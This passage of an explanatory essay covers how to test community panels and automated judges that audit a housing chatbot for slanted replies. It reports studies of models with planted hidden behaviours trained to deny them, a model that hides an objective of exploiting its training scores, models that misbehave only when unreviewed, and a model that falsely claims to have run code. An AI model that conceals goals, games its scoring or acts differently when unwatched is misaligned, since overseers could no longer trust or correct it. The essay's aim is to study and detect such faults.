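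The facilitators must not see the list either, because a facilitator who knows that a bundle is slanted may linger over it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly advises that human raters should ideally not know what results the researcher expects. Afterwards, the organisers can ask the facilitators to guess which bundles came from the slanted version. If they do much better than chance, they found out somehow. Panel members should know that some bundles are tests, but not how many, since people who hear that half are slanted may simply flag half.

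Suppose the audit covers 50 planted and 50 clean bundles, and flags 30 of the planted ones and 5 of the clean ones. Its hit rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. The organisers can calculate the same figures for each member from that member's first private ratings.

A flag on a planted bundle should count as a detection only if the participant's reason matches the planted fault. Someone who flags the bundle because the replies sound curt has not noticed the missing tribunal. The same rule has to apply to clean bundles, so a complaint about curtness there doesn't count as a false alarm about the tribunal. The checkers should review that complaint like any other flag, because a clean bundle can contain a real fault that nobody planted.

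Even a perfect reader would make some mistakes, because the number of mentions varies by chance. Someone who counted every mention in bundles of 25 replies and set the cutoff between 12 and 13 mentions would have a hit rate of about 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Those rates are the right benchmark for the panel's score, rather than 100% and zero.

### How automated and expert auditors do

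Researchers have already built many models with hidden faults to test professional auditing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained models either on conversations that showed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour, which produced 56 models.

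The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that each model had a planted behaviour. It questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text.

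Success depended heavily on which behaviour the researchers had planted and how they had trained the model to show it. Using ordinary chat, the auditor found a strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Averaged across all the tools, its success rate on the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% with the kind of training that was easiest to audit and 22.2% with the hardest.

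There is less evidence about human experts. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. Because only four teams took part, the success rate among similar teams could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

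A community panel could also take the AuditBench test. If it chatted with the models, made ten guesses and succeeded 30% of the time, its result would be close to the automated auditor's with the same access, even though 30% looks low on its own. But that auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a newer one might score higher.

The bigger problem is that every AuditBench model is flawed, so the test, like the book experiment, can't measure false alarms. Organisers who use these models should add some without flaws and accept "nothing is wrong" as an answer.

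The researchers sometimes gave the auditor summaries of 50 conversations that another program had picked out as odd or worrying. With the summaries, its success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found deference to users more often (41 of 64 attempts) but the concern for animals less often (37 of 64). It also questioned the model only about a third as much, and in half of its attempts it pursued suspicions taken from the summaries. A panel that starts with a few striking examples might narrow its search in the same way.

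### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A panel that is good at finding planted faults might be bad at finding natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their own models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely, because training a model for one narrow purpose changes only a small part of it.

Planting a fault can also cause other damage. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. A panel that flagged the second model for its repetition would seem to have found the planted fault. Damage can also make the audit harder. Another set of models had learned to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reasons for an auditor to examine.

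Sometimes a model barely shows the fault planted in it. Before using smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether each one showed its planted behaviour. They decided in advance that a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, and the models meant to show flattery, self-promotion and a preference for Russia were among those that failed. This test was stricter than the one Sheshadri and colleagues had used, but if a panel missed flattery in such a model, the reason might be the model rather than the panel's ability.

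Certifying that a model is clean is also hard. Kane and colleagues built five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the replies. Ten ways of provoking the fault, with 100 replies each, produced it no more often than in clean models. Retraining a small part of each model on examples that openly showed the fault did distinguish the two groups, because models that already had the fault learned it faster. The researchers have not yet compared this method with others in a realistic audit.

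Readers can't find a fault that never appears in the transcripts, so organisers need to test both the readers and the way transcripts are collected. They can test the readers by giving the panel bundles of slanted transcripts. Starting with a slanted chatbot and collecting conversations as usual tests whether the fault reaches the readers.

Several precautions make planted faults more realistic. Wang and colleagues had a language model try to tell models with planted faults from the originals by their reasoning on maths problems. Accuracy near 50% means the planting left no obvious trace in that reasoning. For the housing chatbot, residents who aren't on the panel could try this with replies about something unrelated, such as changing a light bulb. If they can pick out the slanted version, the planting has changed more than it should. Wang and colleagues also made the altered models more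 natural by averaging their internal settings with the original's, though this somewhat weakened the planted behaviour. Organisers can also plant faults by several methods and at several strengths, and report the hit rate for each.

Tests can also include faults that nobody planted. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes says it has run code when it can't. Kane and colleagues used both as test cases. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would be another good test case if OpenAI supplied replies from that version and the version it restored. But these faults are known because somebody noticed them, so they are probably easier to find than faults nobody has noticed yet.

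### Rare faults and false alarms

Half the cases in a test may contain planted faults, but faults may be rare in real use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a fault, and the audit has the same rates as before. It would flag 12 of the 20 faulty conversations and 98 (10%) of the 980 sound ones, so only 12 of its 110 flags would be right.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
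|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 1 | 92% |

Even if the audit found all 20 faults, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean its precision rose only from 11% to 17%. In a test where half the cases are planted faults, the original hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 86%. An organiser who published that figure would badly mislead people about the audit's precision in real use.

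For any share of faulty cases, π, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hit rate} \times \pi}{\text{hit rate} \times \pi + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

It takes many clean cases to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. A panel that flagged none of 300 clean cases could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%. This is another reason to check flags against new replies before believing them. People may also flag less readily when faults are rare, so the rates from a test where half the cases have planted faults might not carry over exactly.

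### The same problem in automated judges

A language model could do the reading instead of people. Srivastav and colleagues, who found ten kinds of covert influence in tests of public models, also tested how well language models detect them. They generated 4,000 replies, half with an obvious example of one of the ten kinds and half without. Some judge models were told which kind to look for, while others were asked only whether the reply was manipulative.

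The table applies their average error rates to 1,000 conversations with 20 faults.

| Judge | Knew what to look for | Faults found (of 20) | Sound conversations flagged (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 17.6 | 98 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 16.0 | 186 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 14.6 | 98 | 13% |
| o3 | No | 9.6 | 29 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 19.6 | 647 | 3% |

Claude Opus 4 missed almost no faults because it flagged so much, including two-thirds of the sound items, much as Ana did with the housing bundles. OpenAI's o3 flagged more cautiously and missed half of the faults. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more faults.

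The researchers then gave three of the judges descriptions of all ten kinds of fault at once. All three flagged more sound replies than before. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 29%, while the share of faults it missed fell from 20% to 9%. A briefing that lists every possible problem might have the same effect on a panel.

Some of these false alarms may have been correct, since a reply can contain manipulation that the researchers hadn't planted. But the test was easy in other ways. The manipulation was overt and fitted into one reply, whereas the housing slant is subtle and spans several replies. Srivastav and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled what a reply free of manipulation looks like outside the laboratory. A recommendation that one user finds helpful may seem like a sales pitch to another, so users who notice the same thing may still disagree about whether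 it is manipulation.

### Judgements without an answer key

Nobody can plant a wrong value judgement and see whether the panel catches it. The organisers have to support the verdict indirectly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes modern validation as a chain of inferences, from a performance to a score and eventually to a decision. For the verdict on the missing tribunal, the chain might be:

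1. The ratings record what the members actually concluded.
2. A similar panel, reading other replies from the same chatbot, would conclude the same.
3. The conclusion fits what residents in general would think if they had looked into it, and the replies fit what tenants really receive.
4. The city is right to act on it.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Forty members might record their views perfectly and be an odd forty.

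AI researchers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports years of criticism that computer scientists mostly fail to define what their tests measure or to show that the tests measure it. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) suggest learning from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring things that have no agreed labels, such as ideology and media bias. They recommend settling what a concept means before deciding how to measure it, partly because people without technical training can join a debate about meaning much more easily than one about measurement. The housing audit's first step, setting the standard, allows for that debate about meaning.

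Ratings may reflect something irrelevant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency, and a housing panel may likewise rate replies higher for being polite. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the usual test is whether a measure agrees with measures of similar things and not with measures of different things. An organiser could rewrite some replies to be curt but mention the tribunal, and others to be charming but omit it. If the members rate the curt replies as more unfair to tenants, they are rating tone.

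### Parallel panels

Running two panels separately tests the second step of the chain. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a similar test at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed about 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers. The organisers divided the reviewers at random, but divided the senior members by hand so that both committees covered the same subjects.

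*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, in 2014. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0%. Each committee rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many of them by chance. Committees that picked papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5% in 2014 and about 35% in 2021. The published rates also imply that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

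A city running a community audit needs two panels to judge many items, because they could easily agree on a single verdict by luck. It also needs to compare their level of agreement with what chance would produce. If two panels judge the same 40 differences between replies to tenants and landlords, and each finds 10 unacceptable, they would disagree on about 15 by chance.

Some disagreement arises because the form allows only one answer. A member who thinks "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are both reasonable may tick either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in choosing an AI judge to replace human raters. The usual method, which treats one forced choice as the right answer, could pick a judge that performed 34% worse than one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Letting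 panel members tick every answer they find reasonable would show whether two panels disagree or are both undecided.

Agreement between panels is limited evidence of validity, because both may have believed the same mistaken expert. Agreement can also come from an undesirable process. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries on similar cases, changing the displayed names so that members didn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because discussion hardened the majority's initial opinion. Such a jury would be reliable without having weighed the arguments very well.

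Disagreement can have a good explanation too. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports on three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, all with the same design and the same question. One was in a place with a wind farm, one in a place with a planned wind farm, and one in a place with neither. In all three, opinions changed most during the stage when members heard from witnesses, but the size and direction of the change depended on who was on the jury. Three juries are too few to separate the effect of the place from chance. Still, someone who wants to repeat a housing panel should draw both panels from the same city with the same lottery. A panel from another city would instead test whether the verdict applies there.

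### Swapped facilitators and framings

Organisers can randomly assign each table a facilitator and one of the two wordings of the tribunal figures (40% mentioned or 60% left out). If the verdicts are about the same across tables, neither the facilitator nor the wording produced them, but this doesn't show that the verdict is right.

A more demanding version of the test swaps the parties. Some tables read the real replies, which tell tenants about the tribunal less often than landlords, and others read altered replies, which tell landlords about it less often. If only the tables with the real replies object, the participants aren't necessarily biased, because they may believe that landlords need less help. But in that case the panel's principle is that the weaker party deserves more help, and it would be inaccurate to report that the panel objects to unequal treatment.

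If there were only a few tables, finding no significant difference between them is weak evidence that they don't differ. The organisers should decide beforehand how large a shift they would accept, and run enough tables to rule out a larger shift.

### Affected people and later complaints

Agreement with affected people mainly shows whether the audit covered the right things. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a test for text that demeans social groups. Members of those groups might point out that the test misses text calling disabled people "inspirational". Similarly, tenants who have been through the tribunal could tell a general panel that its form has no place to record advice that comes too late to be useful. If both panels use a good form and still reach different verdicts, neither has failed.

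Another possible test is whether the audit predicts what happens later. Wallach and colleagues suggest checking measurements against what is already known about a concept, for example that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints. The housing panel could rate 40 topics for seriousness, and the organisers could then count the complaints about each topic over the next six months. They would need to keep the ratings sealed until then, because publicity would itself produce complaints. But sealing the ratings is hard to defend if the panel has found something serious, so it may be better to use existing complaints that the panel has not seen.

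Testing validity goes beyond testing reliability. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a program that scored treatment plans for 19 rheumatology cases. Its two scores were fairly reproducible across two runs, at 0.83 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The program's developers have not yet studied whether the scores track harm to patients, but they plan to.

Complaints are a poor measure of the chatbot's failure to mention the tribunal, though, since tenants rarely know what they missed. If judged by complaints, a panel that rated this fault as the most serious would seem to have predicted badly. A better test would be to contact a random sample of tenants who used the chatbot, tell them what it had left out, and ask whether they would have wanted to know. The organisers could then see whether the faults the panel rated as serious are also the ones that bother these tenants most.

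The last step, from verdict to action, depends on the consequences of acting. A company could respond to the audit by adding a sentence about the tribunal to every reply, even replies about cleaning a carpet. The chatbot would then pass a repeat of the audit, but tenants might learn to skip the sentence.

### How many cases and how many panels

Suppose the organisers expect the audit to find about 60% of planted faults and want to know the figure to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of planted cases they need is

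$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 92$$

The 92 cases have to be independent, which is difficult to arrange. If the tribunal were missing from every bundle, a member who noticed this once would look for it in the rest, and the result would apply only to that slant. If the organisers planted eight different slants in 11 or 12 bundles each, and results for the same slant had a correlation of 0.5, the 92 bundles would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 25 points instead of 10.

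Adding 92 clean cases would let the organisers estimate a 10% false-alarm rate to within about 6 percentage points. That margin still leaves a lot of uncertainty when faults are rare. In the example with 20 faults in 1,000 conversations, the share of flagged conversations that contain a fault could range from about 7% to 24% before any checks.

This test takes a lot of reading. If each case compares 25 replies to tenants with 25 to landlords and takes half an hour to read, 184 cases with 12 readers each would take 1,104 hours. Each member of a 40-person panel would need to read for almost 28 hours, nearly all the time available in a four-day citizens' jury. Most organisers will have to recruit extra readers for the test or accept a wider margin.

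Verdicts need a different calculation. The group shifts that Goyal and colleagues measured suggest that people no longer give independent answers after they have talked to each other. Suppose that after discussion, the ratings of any two members of the same panel correlate at 0.3, while ratings from different panels are unrelated. The formula for shared errors then gives the number of independent ratings that would be as informative as the ratings of 120 people.

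| How 120 people are divided | Worth this many independent ratings |
|---|---|
| 2 panels of 60 | 6 |
| 4 panels of 30 | 12 |
| 10 panels of 12 | 28 |
| 20 panels of 6 | 48 |

Doubling the two large panels to 120 members each would raise their combined effective sample size only from 6.4 to 6.5 independent raters, because the extra members would hear the same persuasive speaker as the rest of their panel. Adding panels helps much more, though very small panels may lack the variety that makes discussion useful. The private ratings collected before the discussion largely avoid the speaker's influence.

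A comparison of two kinds of facilitator also depends on the number of tables. The most lopsided result possible is that every table with one kind of facilitator is stricter than every table with the other. With three tables of each kind, this would happen by chance 10% of the time. Four of each is the fewest for which it would be reasonably convincing, since chance would then produce it about 3% of the time. These percentages are the same whether each table has five people or fifteen.

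### Results that would count as failure

Without limits set in advance, organisers could explain away almost any result. They could call the audit reliable if two panels agreed, and treat disagreement as a sign of the city's diversity. Kane and colleagues set their limits before checking the AuditBench models and then reported that six of the 13 had failed. The organisers of the housing audit could publish something like the table below before the first session. The exact figures can be debated until then, but should not change afterwards.

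| Result | What the organisers could no longer claim |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for d′ on planted cases includes zero | That the panel can notice slants |
| At the rarity expected in real use, fewer than half of the faults that pass the check would be real | That the list of faults is fit to publish |
| Two general panels disagree about as often as chance predicts | That another panel would reach the same verdicts |
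| Support for a verdict differs by more than 10 points between facilitators or framings | That the verdict is the panel's own |
| Ratings of unfairness follow the tone of the replies more closely than their content | That the panel is judging fairness |
| Tenants who learn what was left out are no more bothered by the "serious" faults than by the "trivial" ones | That the ratings reflect what matters to users |

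The test also fails if outsiders can tell the slanted chatbot from the clean one by its answers about light bulbs, or if the facilitators can guess which bundles were planted. In either case, a high score would not be evidence that the panel can detect faults, and the organisers would have to plant new ones and start again.
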